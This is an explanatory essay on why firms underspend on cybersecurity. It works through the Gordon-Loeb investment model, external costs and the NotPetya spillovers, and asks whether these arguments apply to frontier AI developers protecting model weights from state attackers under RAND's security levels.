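# Why firms underspend on cybersecurity, and whether the reasons apply to frontier AI developers facing state attackers

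## What it means to underinvest in security

Cybersecurity spending is the money and time an organisation spends to keep intruders away from its computers and data. It includes software, guards and staff time, as well as work slowed by passwords and approvals. Since about 2001, a group of economists and computer scientists has argued that firms spend too little on it. The argument now extends to the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which foreign intelligence services have reason to steal. People who say firms spend "too little" use at least three different standards of comparison.

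### Where a firm should stop spending

No firm can buy perfect security, so economists ask how much each additional dollar spent on it reduces expected loss, which is the probability of a breach multiplied by the damage it would do. The first dollars usually reduce expected loss a lot because they go to cheap fixes for common weaknesses, and later dollars reduce it less.

A hypothetical online pharmacy holds its customers' medical and payment records. A breach would cost the pharmacy $1 million in repairs and lost business. It would cost the customers another $3 million through fraud and the exposure of their records, and no court would make the pharmacy pay for that. The $3 million is an external cost, meaning harm from a breach that falls on people or firms other than the one breached. The pharmacy buys security in blocks that cost $30,000 a year each.

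| Yearly spending | Chance of a breach that year | Expected loss the last block saves the pharmacy | Expected loss the last block saves everyone, pharmacy included |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | – | – |
| $30,000 | 12% | $80,000 | $320,000 |
| $60,000 | 8% | $40,000 | $160,000 |
| $90,000 | 6% | $20,000 | $80,000 |
| $120,000 | 5% | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| $150,000 | 4.5% | $5,000 | $20,000 |

An owner who cares only about the pharmacy's money stops at $60,000, the private optimum, because the next block of spending costs $30,000 and saves the pharmacy only $20,000. (If the pharmacy could adjust its spending dollar by dollar, the private optimum would be the point where the last dollar spent reduces its own expected loss by one dollar.) If the customers' losses count as well, the best stopping point is $120,000, the social optimum. Moving from $60,000 to $120,000 would leave the pharmacy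 $30,000 a year worse off and its customers $90,000 a year better off. The owner who stops at $60,000 has therefore not miscalculated, and better advice would not change the decision.

Even at the social optimum, the pharmacy has a one-in-twenty chance of a breach each year, so a breach alone is poor evidence of underspending. The right amount of extra spending is also less than the harm at stake. At the private optimum, customers face an expected loss of $240,000 a year, but only $60,000 more of security is worth buying on their behalf. *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) shows that, in a standard model of security investment, counting external costs raises optimal spending by at most 37% of the expected external loss.

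### How economists came to the subject

External costs were already familiar from the study of pollution, but the idea entered computer security largely through a puzzle about cash machines. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, had noticed that when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the burden of proof fell on the bank in the United States but on the customer in Britain. British banks nevertheless spent more on security than American ones, and suffered more fraud. As Anderson (2012) recalls in *Security Economics*, the economist Hal Varian suggested in 2000 that this was moral hazard, in which a party is careless because someone else bears the losses. Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard*, presented in December 2001, stated a general rule that security is likely to fail when the party able to protect a system is not the one that suffers from its failure. He illustrated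 this with Varian's example of a computer user who would pay $100 to protect a machine from attack but not $1 to stop others from using it to attack Amazon. There was earlier work, including a 1991 report by the US National Research Council, but it was scattered until the first Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, held at Berkeley in June 2002, established the field. Anderson and Moore surveyed the results in *Science* four years later, in *The Economics of Information Security*, and judged that bad incentives cause security failures at least as often as bad design does.

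The bank case shows that a budget is only a rough measure of security. The banks that spent more got less protection from it, because their staff had little reason to take complaints seriously. Comparing two firms' budgets may therefore not be a reliable way to tell which is safer.

### Three different shortfalls

Suppose the pharmacy spends only $30,000. Spending another $30,000 on security would save it $40,000, so it is spending less than its private optimum. This is a mismanagement shortfall. To establish one, an investigator needs facts about the firm itself, mainly what breaches cost it and what the measures it skipped would have cost and prevented.

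*Economics and Internet Security* (Moore and Anderson, 2011) describes a model by Rainer Böhme and Moore in which a firm has many weak points and does not know which one an attacker will find cheapest to exploit. If the firm can invest only once and is uncertain enough, it protects nothing. If it can invest repeatedly, it may sensibly wait for attackers to reveal the weak point and then repair it. Moore and Anderson consider this uncertainty as powerful an explanation of underinvestment as external costs. The firm that waits spends too little given the true odds, but it may be right to wait given what its managers could have known, which is surely the fairer test of management.

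An externality shortfall is the gap between the private optimum and the social optimum, $60,000 in the pharmacy's case. Showing one requires evidence of who else bears the losses, how large those losses are, and how much of them returns to the firm through lawsuits, fines or departing customers. Moore and Anderson give the example of electricity companies that save money by sending control messages over the internet. A long power cut would cost society far more than the company would lose in revenue, so they expect the company to underprotect its systems even if it calculates perfectly. The Council of Economic Advisers called this "rational underinvestment" in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018).

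The remaining standard is the protection gap, the difference between a firm's security and the security needed to stop a named class of attacker, regardless of cost. Demonstrating a gap doesn't require figures on losses. One can hire a team to attack the firm as that attacker would, or compare the firm's defences with the methods the attacker is known to use. Suppose keeping out a determined foreign intelligence service would cost the pharmacy $5 million a year. At its social optimum, the pharmacy would then have a very large protection gap, but closing it would be a waste, because even a breach every year would cost everyone together only $4 million a year.

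Proving one of these claims therefore does not prove the others. A firm that neglects its own trade secrets may be mismanaged without harming anyone else. Excellent managers may run a firm whose failures would injure millions, and that firm may even spend up to the social optimum already if a regulator or a nervous board has pushed it past its private one. A break-in by a spy agency shows a protection gap against that agency, but not whether more spending would have been worthwhile. The remedies also differ. Better information can cure mismanagement, but it does not fix an externality shortfall, where the firm needs a reason to care about other people's losses.

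The claims also differ in how hard they are to prove. Proving a shortfall from either mismanagement or externalities requires estimates of loss, which are poor. Companies that sell security benefit from high estimates, while victims often stay quiet to protect their reputations. In 2009, AT&T's chief security officer told the US Congress that cybercriminals made more than $1 trillion a year in profit. Moore and Anderson call this figure implausible. It would have been about 7% of American GDP, and larger than the whole information technology industry.

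### Frontier AI developers, model weights and state attackers

A frontier AI developer is a company building the most capable general AI models of its time. Its most concentrated asset is the file containing a model's weights, the enormous set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, the weights embody the data, research and computing that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023. Someone who copies the file gets the trained model without doing that work or paying for it. The thief still needs computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, but it may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights. The developer's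 monitoring and usage restrictions don't apply to the stolen copy.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that stolen model weights give a thief a working capability at once, whereas a stolen training method helps only a thief who has the computing power, data and engineers to apply it. Research ideas can still be worth more in the long run, because they improve every later model.

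The theft of a model's weights would cause both kinds of loss described in the pharmacy example. The developer would lose some of its commercial lead, which is a private cost. If the thief used the model to attack hospitals or develop weapons, the victims would bear an external cost. RAND similarly says that developers have always had a commercial motive to protect their models, and that the public also has an interest in protecting them because future models may matter to national security.

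State attackers are intelligence services, militaries and groups working for them, with goals other than profit. They make the pharmacy's table less reliable, because every probability in it depends on who the attackers are. A criminal gives up when breaking in costs more than the loot is worth, but a government may keep going. It can also draw on an organisation built for such attacks. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, and an estimate that North Korea's cyber forces cost $400 million to $800 million.

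The different meanings of underinvestment are easy to confuse when the attackers are states. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that developers already have market and reputational reasons to guard their intellectual property, along with the money and expertise to do it, but responds that market incentives may still not lead them to protect their systems adequately, particularly against highly capable states. "Adequately" could mean up to the social optimum or well enough to keep the state out. The argument about incentives concerns whether developers reach the social optimum. Keeping the state out is an engineering problem, and a developer with perfect incentives might still fail at it.

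### The RAND security levels

The usual scale for describing gaps in the protection of model weights comes from RAND, whose researchers drew on interviews with some 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND defines each level by the attacker that a system at that level should stop, and describes each attacker by the size of a single operation.

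| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time for one operation | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and the firm's own insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million |
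| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their highest-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

RAND's attacker budgets exclude what the attacker already has, such as a state's infrastructure built over decades and its legal power to intercept communications. RAND places insiders in Security Level 3 (SL3) because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, although a disgruntled researcher has little money and a great deal of access.

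SL4 and SL5 are the security levels for defending against state attackers, and they differ in how much priority the state gives to stealing the weights. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of targets ever face an SL5-class operation. The assurance is also weaker at higher levels. An SL1 system can "likely thwart" amateurs, while one could plausibly claim that an SL5 system stops most top-priority operations.

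RAND listed sample measures for each level. SL1 needs little more than modern commercial products with sensible settings, and SL2 needs industry best practice applied without gaps. At SL3 the developer lets fewer people reach the weights and monitors those who still can. At SL4 it enforces limits at the critical points in hardware rather than software, and has four independent layers of defence. SL5 calls for eight layers, and for storing the weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is in use. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible and thought reaching it would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a draft standard for AI data centres that aims at SL5.

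RAND's experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed widely about state attackers. Their opinions ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would already keep everyone out to thinking no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation. When someone says a company falls short of SL5, it is therefore quite uncertain what SL5 would take.

RAND states that its security levels do not by themselves imply what security anyone requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale to research ideas, allow that a developer might reasonably protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2. Their experts argued hard over the costliest measures, such as vetting staff to government standards and restricting researchers' travel. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense, but generally not about whether strong security was necessary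 or would be expensive. Whether it is worth the expense depends on how much a theft would harm the developer and everyone else.

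## How much a self-interested firm should spend: the Gordon-Loeb model

The pharmacy's owner could find the private optimum from a table listing the chance of a breach at each level of spending. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002), Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland replaced the table with a formula. They cited a survey in which 91% of organisations had detected a breach within a year, and those that put a figure on their losses had lost more than $2 million on average. That suggested firms were spending too little, although breaches alone are poor evidence of underspending. The Gordon-Loeb model calculates a firm's private optimum, and a later extension added external costs.

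### The firm's problem

The model covers one set of information, such as a customer list or a strategic plan, over a single period. Someone attacks it with probability t, and a successful attack costs the firm λ dollars. The potential loss, L, is t times λ. Gordon and Loeb treat t as fixed because a firm usually has more control over its defences than over who attacks it. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attack succeeds given the firm's existing defences. If the firm does nothing more, its expected loss is vL.

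Suppose the firm spends z more dollars. The breach function, S(z,v), gives the probability that an attack then succeeds. Gordon and Loeb assume three things about it:

- Information that nobody can breach stays safe whatever the firm spends.
- If the firm spends nothing more, the probability of a successful attack stays at v.
- Each additional dollar lowers the probability, but by less than the dollar before it. Enough money brings the probability as close to zero as the firm likes, but never all the way.

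Spending z lowers the expected loss from vL to S(z,v)L. The firm chooses z to make its net benefit as large as possible:

[v − S(z,v)]L − z

Let S′ be the change in the breach probability from one more dollar, which is a negative number. The net benefit peaks where

−S′(z,v) × L = 1

The left side is what the last dollar saves and the right side is what it costs, so the private optimum is where the two are equal. Because returns diminish, there is only one such point. If even the first dollar would save less than a dollar, the firm should spend nothing.

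To get a figure out of this, one needs a formula for S. Gordon and Loeb studied two. The simpler is a fraction:

S(z,v) = v/(αz+1)^β

Here α (above zero) and β (at least 1) describe how productive security spending is. The slope of this function is −αβv/(αz+1)^(β+1). Putting it into the condition above and solving for z gives the optimal spending:

z = [(αβvL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1]/α

### A worked example

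For example, a firm with v = 0.6, L = $10 million, α = 0.00001 and β = 1 has an expected loss of $6 million. With these values of α and β, the first $100,000 of spending halves the breach probability. The product αβvL is 60, and its square root is about 7.75, so the optimal spending is (7.75 − 1)/0.00001, or about $675,000. That is 11% of the expected loss, and it lowers the breach probability to 0.6/7.75, or just under 8%.

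| Spending | Breach probability | Remaining expected loss | Spending plus expected loss | What the next dollar saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60% | $6,000,000 | $6,000,000 | $60.00 |
| $100,000 | 30% | $3,000,000 | $3,100,000 | $15.00 |
| $300,000 | 15% | $1,500,000 | $1,800,000 | $3.75 |
| $675,000 | 7.7% | $775,000 | $1,450,000 | $1.00 |
| $1,000,000 | 5.5% | $545,000 | $1,545,000 | $0.50 |
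| $2,000,000 | 2.9% | $286,000 | $2,286,000 | $0.14 |

With this breach function, spending too little costs a firm more than spending too much by a similar amount. A firm that spends $375,000 too little is $350,000 worse off than it could be, while one that spends $325,000 too much is only $95,000 worse off. A manager who is unsure of the figures would therefore do better to err on the high side.

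Optimal spending also grows more slowly than the potential loss. If the potential loss rises fourfold, to $40 million, optimal spending only about doubles, to $1.45 million, and falls to 6% of the expected loss. If the firm's vulnerability is already at or below 1/(αβL), which is 1% in the original example, it should spend nothing more.

### When spending nothing is optimal

The other formula that Gordon and Loeb studied puts spending in an exponent:

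S(z,v) = v^(αz+1)

The same condition now gives

z = ln[αvL × ln(1/v)]/[α × ln(1/v)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. With the figures from the example, the optimum is about $670,000, almost what it was before. The breach probability that remains is 2%, however, instead of nearly 8%. Two firms could therefore have the same vulnerability, the same potential loss and almost the same budget, all of it well judged, and one would still be four times as likely to suffer a breach.

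Under the fraction formula, a more vulnerable firm always spends at least as much as a less vulnerable one, but under the exponent formula, spending rises with vulnerability and then falls back to zero. If α is 0.00001, the first $100,000 squares the breach probability. This reduces a probability of 0.5 to 0.25, a fall of 25 percentage points, but it reduces 0.1 to 0.01 and 0.9 to 0.81, falls of only 9 points each. A firm with low vulnerability has little risk to remove, and the same spending does little to reduce the risk of a highly vulnerable firm. For a potential loss of $400,000, Gordon and Loeb calculate that the firm should spend nothing if its vulnerability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.7.

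Gordon and Loeb give a company's plan to sell one of its divisions as an example of information too exposed to be worth protecting. So many people inside and outside the company know about such a plan that watching them all would cost more than the secret is worth. Gordon and Loeb advise managers to judge a security measure by how much it reduces expected loss, not by how exposed the information already is.

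How far to trust this result depends on whether the exponent formula resembles any real defence. Willemson (2010), in *Extending the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, doubts that its plain form does. If an attack is certain to succeed at the start (v = 1), the formula keeps it certain to succeed however much the firm spends, which is implausible for most information. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, shows that optimal spending never falls as vulnerability rises if a dollar always lowers the breach probability by at least as much for a more vulnerable firm as for a less vulnerable one. Of the two formulas, only the fraction formula meets this condition. Anyone arguing that a badly exposed firm is right to give up must therefore show that its security spending is less effective than other firms'.

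### The 37% ceiling

The model's best-known result is that, under either formula, optimal spending never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. The optimum is often much lower. With the fraction formula and β = 1, it is at most 25% of the expected loss, and this limit rises towards 37% only as β grows.

Gordon and Loeb proved this separately for each formula and left open whether it held for every breach function that met their assumptions. It does not, but Lelarge proved it for a broad class of breach functions, those that are "log-convex" in spending. This means that the function's logarithm is a convex curve, so each dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The condition is stricter than Gordon and Loeb's assumption, which only requires each dollar to remove fewer percentage points than the last.

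The proof is short. Let R be the expected loss that remains at the optimum. The last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar, which is a proportion 1/R of it. By log-convexity, every earlier dollar removed at least that proportion. Going backwards from the optimum to zero spending, the expected loss must therefore grow at least as fast as a debt at compound interest of 1/R per dollar:

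vL ≥ R × e^(z/R)

Rearranging gives

z/(vL) ≤ (z/R) × e^(−z/R)

The right side is at most 1/e, and it equals 1/e only when z equals R, meaning the firm spends exactly as much as it still expects to lose. In the worked example, the first dollar removes nearly eight times as large a proportion of the risk as the last, so the optimum is 11%, far below the 37% ceiling.

In Lelarge's model, a firm chooses among protections, each of which has a price and multiplies the breach probability by some factor below one. Their effects are independent, and an attacker has to get past all of them. If the firm can buy fractions of a protection and buys the most cost-effective ones first, the breach function is log-convex. Layers of defence such as those RAND recommends for model weights come close to this, provided that they fail independently. Locks on separate doors of a building do not, because if an attacker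 will try both doors, locking one achieves very little until the other is locked too.

The ceiling applies only to new spending, on top of the defences that already determine v, so one cannot compare it with a firm's whole security budget. It is a share of the expected loss, which may be far smaller than the damage a breach would do. It is also a maximum, and if the firm in the example treated 37% as a target, it would spend $2.2 million and end up about $1 million worse off than at its optimum. Where log-convexity holds, a firm that spends more than the ceiling is spending too much for its own good. A firm that spends less may or may not be underinvesting, because its private optimum is also below the ceiling.

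### Counterexamples

The simplest exception to the ceiling arises when security has a fixed cost. Gordon and Loeb assume that the firm already has some security staff and equipment, so every additional dollar does at least a little good. Suppose the firm in the example must first pay $2 million for a monitoring centre before any other spending has an effect. It should still go ahead, because the further $675,000 of spending brings a net benefit of about $4.55 million before subtracting the cost of the centre. Its total spending would be 45% of the expected loss. If the centre cost more than $4.55 million, the firm should spend nothing.

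Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples in 2006. He tried breach functions of several shapes, including a straight line and an S-shaped logistic curve (summarised in Krutilla, Alexeev and colleagues, 2021, *The Benefits and Costs of Cybersecurity Risk Reduction*). On an S-shaped curve, the first dollars accomplish little and the middle ones much more, as when a firm buys alarms and only later hires people to respond to them. The best level of spending can then jump from zero to a large sum when vulnerability rises slightly, and it can exceed 37% of the expected loss.

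The straight-line case is the clearest example of why the ceiling can fail. If complete protection against an expected loss of $6 million costs $5.9 million, and half the money buys half the protection, the firm should spend the full $5.9 million. It would then be spending 98% of the expected loss for a net gain of $100,000.

Hausken's functions mostly depart from Gordon and Loeb's assumptions, so they left the original question open. Willemson (2006) settled it in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, using the breach function v(1 − z/b)^k, where b is the price of complete protection. Optimal spending can reach ((k−1)/k)^(k−1) of the expected loss, which approaches 50% as k falls towards 2. In the worked example, with k just above 2 and complete protection costing about $6 million, the firm should spend roughly $3 million.

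This function reaches zero, which breaks Gordon and Loeb's rule that no amount of spending buys perfect security. Willemson fixed this by changing the function's tail, far enough beyond the optimum that the optimum stayed the same. He then dropped a technical requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous, which allows k to fall towards 1. As it does, the function becomes almost a straight line and optimal spending approaches the whole expected loss.

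None of this contradicts Lelarge, since Willemson's function is not log-convex. The last dollars spent remove all the remaining risk, which is a larger percentage than any earlier dollars removed. Gordon, Loeb and Zhou (2016), in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, accept that the 37% rule can fail when Lelarge's conditions are not met, and credit the mathematician Yuliy Baryshnikov with a similar generalisation in 2012. Krutilla and colleagues go further and say Baryshnikov showed that log-convexity is necessary for the result. That seems too strong for any particular firm. If complete protection cost only a tenth of the expected loss, Willemson's firm would spend less than a tenth, so the 37% ceiling would hold without log-convexity.

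### Security that lasts and attacks that come in bursts

The original model covers one period, as if everything the firm bought were worthless at the end of it. Krutilla and colleagues instead treat security as an asset, made up of equipment, software and trained staff, that loses a fraction δ of its value each year. The money invested in it could also have earned an annual return r elsewhere. The firm should then build up the asset until the last dollar's worth saves r + δ dollars a year, compared with a full dollar in the one-period model.

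Security is therefore cheaper than the 2002 model implies, so a firm should have more of it. If the $6 million in the worked example is a yearly expected loss and r + δ is 0.3, the firm should hold about $1.3 million of security assets, which cost around $394,000 a year to maintain and lower the breach probability to about 4%. The firm then spends less each year than in the one-period model and faces about half the risk. In Krutilla and colleagues' own illustration, with r + δ between 0.13 and 0.53, the optimal assets prevent 59% to 84% of expected losses, compared with 37% in the one-period version.

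The yearly cost still never exceeds 37% of the yearly expected loss. The value of the assets can be as high as 0.37/(r + δ) times that loss, or 2.8 times at the bottom of that range. A firm building its defences from scratch may therefore be right to spend far more than 37% of the yearly expected loss in its first year.

Attacks also tend to come in bursts, for instance after someone discovers a flaw in widely used software. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) represents this with a Hawkes process, in which each attack makes further attacks more likely for a while. The paper's hypothetical organisation faces about 60 attacks a year, each costing $10,000 if it succeeds, and can adjust its spending continuously. The best policy lowers expected losses over the year from $395,000 to $142,000. For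 an organisation that starts with almost no security, the net benefit is up to 15% higher than with the best constant rate of spending.

Very little of that 15% comes from reacting to bursts. Callegaro and colleagues also tested a schedule fixed in advance by someone who knows the average number of attacks but ignores clustering. When the organisation starts with no security, the reactive policy beats that schedule by at most 0.6%, so most of the advantage over constant spending must come from spending early, while there is still time to benefit. Getting the average wrong matters much more than ignoring clustering. A schedule that assumes 27 attacks a year, when about 60 arrive, does 8% to 11% worse than the reactive policy. The model assumes that losses do not grow during a burst and that the organisation cares only about averages. Reacting quickly might be worth more if either assumption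 were relaxed.

### What the model leaves out

In that model, nobody chooses the target of a burst of attacks. The 2002 model treats attackers the same way, and Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that it doesn't consider how attackers respond to new defences. A thief who finds one company well protected may move on to another or bring better tools. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) allows the attacker to invest as well. The defender's best spending is then generally well above the Gordon-Loeb figure, and a small change in the initial vulnerability can shift it abruptly.

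The firm in the model is also risk-neutral, meaning that it considers a 60% chance of losing $10 million just as bad as a certain loss of $6 million. This assumption is reasonable for a large company facing modest losses. A firm that would go bankrupt if it lost $10 million should be willing to pay more than the model recommends. Gordon and Loeb therefore restrict the model to losses below some very large amount, and say they do not intend it for national or public assets, or for cases where a loss could be catastrophic. The weights of a frontier AI model might fall under either exclusion, so the 37% ceiling may not apply to them.

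Gordon and Loeb also did not model conflicts between senior executives and the head of security, who may want different budgets. They left out single purchases that protect several sets of information at once, as most network security does.

### Measuring a breach function

To use the model, a firm must know how much its spending reduces the probability of a breach. The table below changes only α in the worked example. With β = 1, this is equivalent to changing the cost of halving the breach probability.

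| Price of halving the breach probability | Optimal spending | Share of expected loss | Remaining breach probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $235,000 | 4% | 2.4% |
| $100,000 | $675,000 | 11% | 7.7% |
| $1,000,000 | $1,450,000 | 24% | 24% |
| $10,000,000 | $0 | 0% | 60% |

An outsider who sees this firm spend $235,000 cannot tell whether that is the right amount or $1.2 million too little without knowing which row of the table describes the firm. The outsider cannot even tell whether the firm should spend more or less, because as security becomes less effective, optimal spending first rises and then falls to zero.

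Gordon, Loeb and Zhou suggest a procedure that needs only rough estimates. A company values each of its databases, estimates the chance of a breach for each, and keeps adding money in blocks of $1 million as long as the next block saves more than it costs. In their example of a hypothetical manufacturer, a $100 million database with an 80% chance of a breach gets $3 million, while one of equal value with a 20% chance gets $4 million. The riskier database gets less because they assume each dollar reduces its risk much more, so that three blocks remove almost all of it. They concede that there is no sure way to find out how productive such spending is.

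The Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), where Gordon and Loeb worked, described the model as empirically tested and at least partially confirmed. In one such test, Hideyuki Tanaka and Kanta Matsuura (2005) used data on Japanese firms and email viruses, and found that the exponent formula fitted better than the fraction. Willemson (2010) calls this evidence "rather remote". Tanaka and Matsuura compared only those two formulas, so a third might have fitted better. They also looked at the ratio of breach probabilities at two levels of spending, and many different functions give the same ratio.

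Twelve years after that test, Naldi and Flamini (2017), in *Calibration of the Gordon-Loeb Models for the Probability of Security Breaches*, still described the model's parameters as hard to estimate. They proposed fitting the formulas to a firm's record of security spending and breach losses over several periods. The number of candidate formulas has also grown. Mazzoccoli and Naldi (2022), in *An Overview of Security Breach Probability Models*, survey linear, convex, concave and mixed functions, and the 37% ceiling holds for only some of them. Callegaro and colleagues (2025) used a breach function with parameter values consistent with an earlier calibration on synthetic data.

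Better records would help, but comparing firms might still mislead. Firms that expect more attacks probably spend more on security and also suffer more breaches, so a simple comparison could make security spending look useless, or even harmful, when it was working well.

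## Costs that fall on others

Even a firm that knew its breach function perfectly would base its spending on L, the loss it bears itself. The law partly determines how much of the damage from a breach counts towards L. The standard example is the puzzle about British and American cash machines.

### Cash machines and the burden of proof

When a customer disputed a transaction as fraudulent, the burden of proof lay with the bank in the United States and with the customer in Britain. British customers therefore often bore losses that would have been part of an American bank's L.

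On that basis alone, British banks should have spent less on security than American ones, yet they spent more. This is consistent with the Gordon-Loeb model if carelessness among the British banks' staff made each dollar of security spending less effective. The firm in the worked example spends about $675,000 and has a breach probability of just under 8%. Suppose a new rule moves half of its loss onto its customers, and its staff become so careless that halving the breach probability costs $1 million instead of $100,000. The firm now does best for itself by spending more, about $732,000, but its breach probability still rises to 35%.

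The banks of the two countries differ in many ways besides this rule, so the case illustrates the mechanism but doesn't prove it. Legal theorists had long held that liability should fall on whoever can best manage the risk. Anderson and Moore give medical records as another example where it doesn't. Hospital directors and insurance companies, who buy the record systems, care about managing accounts and controlling costs, while patients care about privacy.

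### Adding external costs to the model

Gordon, Loeb, William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou added external costs to the model in 2015. Let k be the external cost divided by the firm's own loss. The potential loss to everyone together is then (1+k)L, and the social optimum is the level of spending where

−S′(z,v) × (1+k)L = 1

The condition for the socially optimal level of spending is the same as the firm's, except that (1+k)L replaces L. At the firm's optimum, the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of loss to the firm and 1+k dollars of loss in total. If k is 9, the firm stops spending when one more dollar would still prevent almost ten dollars of damage.

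For the fraction formula with β = 1, the social optimum is

z = [√(αvL(1+k)) − 1]/α

The table applies this to the worked example, where αvL is 60.

| External cost ÷ firm's own loss (k) | Social optimum | Multiple of the private optimum | √(1+k) | Breach probability at the social optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $675,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 7.7% |
| 1 | $995,000 | 1.48 | 1.41 | 5.5% |
| 4 | $1,632,000 | 2.42 | 2.24 | 3.5% |
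| 9 | $2,350,000 | 3.48 | 3.16 | 2.4% |

When k is 9, moving from the private to the social optimum would leave the firm about $1.1 million worse off and everyone else about $4.8 million better off.

With k at 9, the expected external loss in the example is $54 million and spending rises by $1.7 million, or 3% of that loss, far below the 2015 paper's limit of 37%. It is safest to apply that limit only to the ceiling on spending, because optimal spending can rise by more than 37% of the added loss when a firm's optimum is at or near zero. If the firm's expected loss were $100,000, its private optimum would be zero. Adding $10,000 of expected external loss would raise the optimum to about $4,900, which is 49% of the addition.

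Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, also interviewed senior executives involved in security spending decisions. The executives gave little or no consideration to external costs. Managers aiming for the private optimum would behave this way, but this doesn't show that the executives had reached it.

### The square-root rule

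Dividing the social optimum by the private one gives

[√(αvL(1+k)) − 1]/[√(αvL) − 1]

As the firm's own expected loss grows, the two 1s matter less and the ratio falls towards √(1+k). The square root comes from diminishing returns. With this breach function, the saving from the next dollar is inversely proportional to the square of αz+1, so the loss at stake must quadruple to justify doubling αz+1.

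A firm that could lose $1 billion instead of $10 million has a private optimum of about $7.6 million. If k is 9, the social optimum is $24.4 million, which is 3.2 times as much, compared with 3.5 times for the smaller firm. The shortfall is almost the same in proportion but ten times as large in dollars. A firm with a great deal to lose may therefore still spend too little for society, because the proportional shortfall depends mostly on how the firm's own loss compares with everyone else's. The same would be true of a developer whose AI model was stolen.

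The square root holds only for β = 1. For other values of β, the ratio tends towards (1+k)^(1/(β+1)), so with β at 2 and k at 9 it is about 2.2. The exponent formula gives a different pattern altogether. There, provided the firm already finds it worthwhile to spend something, external costs add a fixed sum to the optimum:

ln(1+k)/[α × ln(1/v)]

In the worked example, the social optimum exceeds the private one by about $136,000 when k is 1 and $451,000 when k is 9, however large the firm's own loss. With k at 9, that gap is 67% of the private optimum for the firm with $10 million to lose, but only 29% for the firm with $1 billion to lose. Under that formula, a large private loss closes most of the proportional gap. Working out the shortfall therefore requires both k and the breach function, which firms find hard to measure.

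### Losses that cancel out

Estimating k takes more than adding up the losses that others report. Farrow's *Integrating Cyber Losses into the Standard Microeconomics of the Consumer and Firm* separates external effects, which third parties suffer without having agreed to them, from "pecuniary" effects, which reach third parties through market prices. If thieves steal card details from a shop, the banks that reissue the cards use up staff time and materials, which is a real cost. If a bank then charges higher interest, the borrowers' loss is the bank's gain, except for the loss from loans that people no longer take out.

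Lost sales are often transfers between firms. When a carmaker cannot deliver and the buyer chooses another make, much of the first company's lost profit becomes the second company's gain. Only the part that nobody gains belongs in a calculation of the social optimum. Farrow points out that even the theft of intellectual property can benefit consumers by bringing new competitors into a market. Economists usually leave the thief's own gain out of the calculation, though some disagree.

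The breached firm may also bear part of a loss that others suffer. A business customer may be contractually entitled to compensation for an outage, or may pay less for a service it considers unreliable. L includes the part the firm bears, so k should include only the rest.

### The customers of NotPetya's victims

On 27 June 2017, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a destructive program disguised as ransomware, through accounting software that Ukrainian firms used for tax reports. It spread from the Ukrainian subsidiaries of multinational companies to their offices around the world. These companies included the shipping company Maersk, which had nearly a fifth of the world's shipping capacity, according to Columbia SIPA (2022).

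Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, used the NotPetya attack to measure how far losses spread. They searched company filings and news reports and identified eight large listed companies that the attack had hit directly, with reported losses totalling $1.8 billion. They then used a database of trading relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those companies.

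The paper compares the change in these firms' profits after the attack with the change at unconnected firms of similar size in the same industry and country. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally. Luck also largely determined which customers the attack reached. In the paper's hypothetical example, one maker of medical equipment ships with Maersk, while a similar one uses a shipping line with no Ukrainian subsidiary.

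The customers' operating profit as a share of assets fell by 1.3 percentage points relative to the comparison group, about a quarter of the sample median. The standard error is 0.6 points, so the data are consistent with a fall of anywhere from 0.1 to 2.5 points. Customers with at most four suppliers in the affected industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Crosignani and colleagues found no significant effect on the victims' suppliers or on the customers' own customers.

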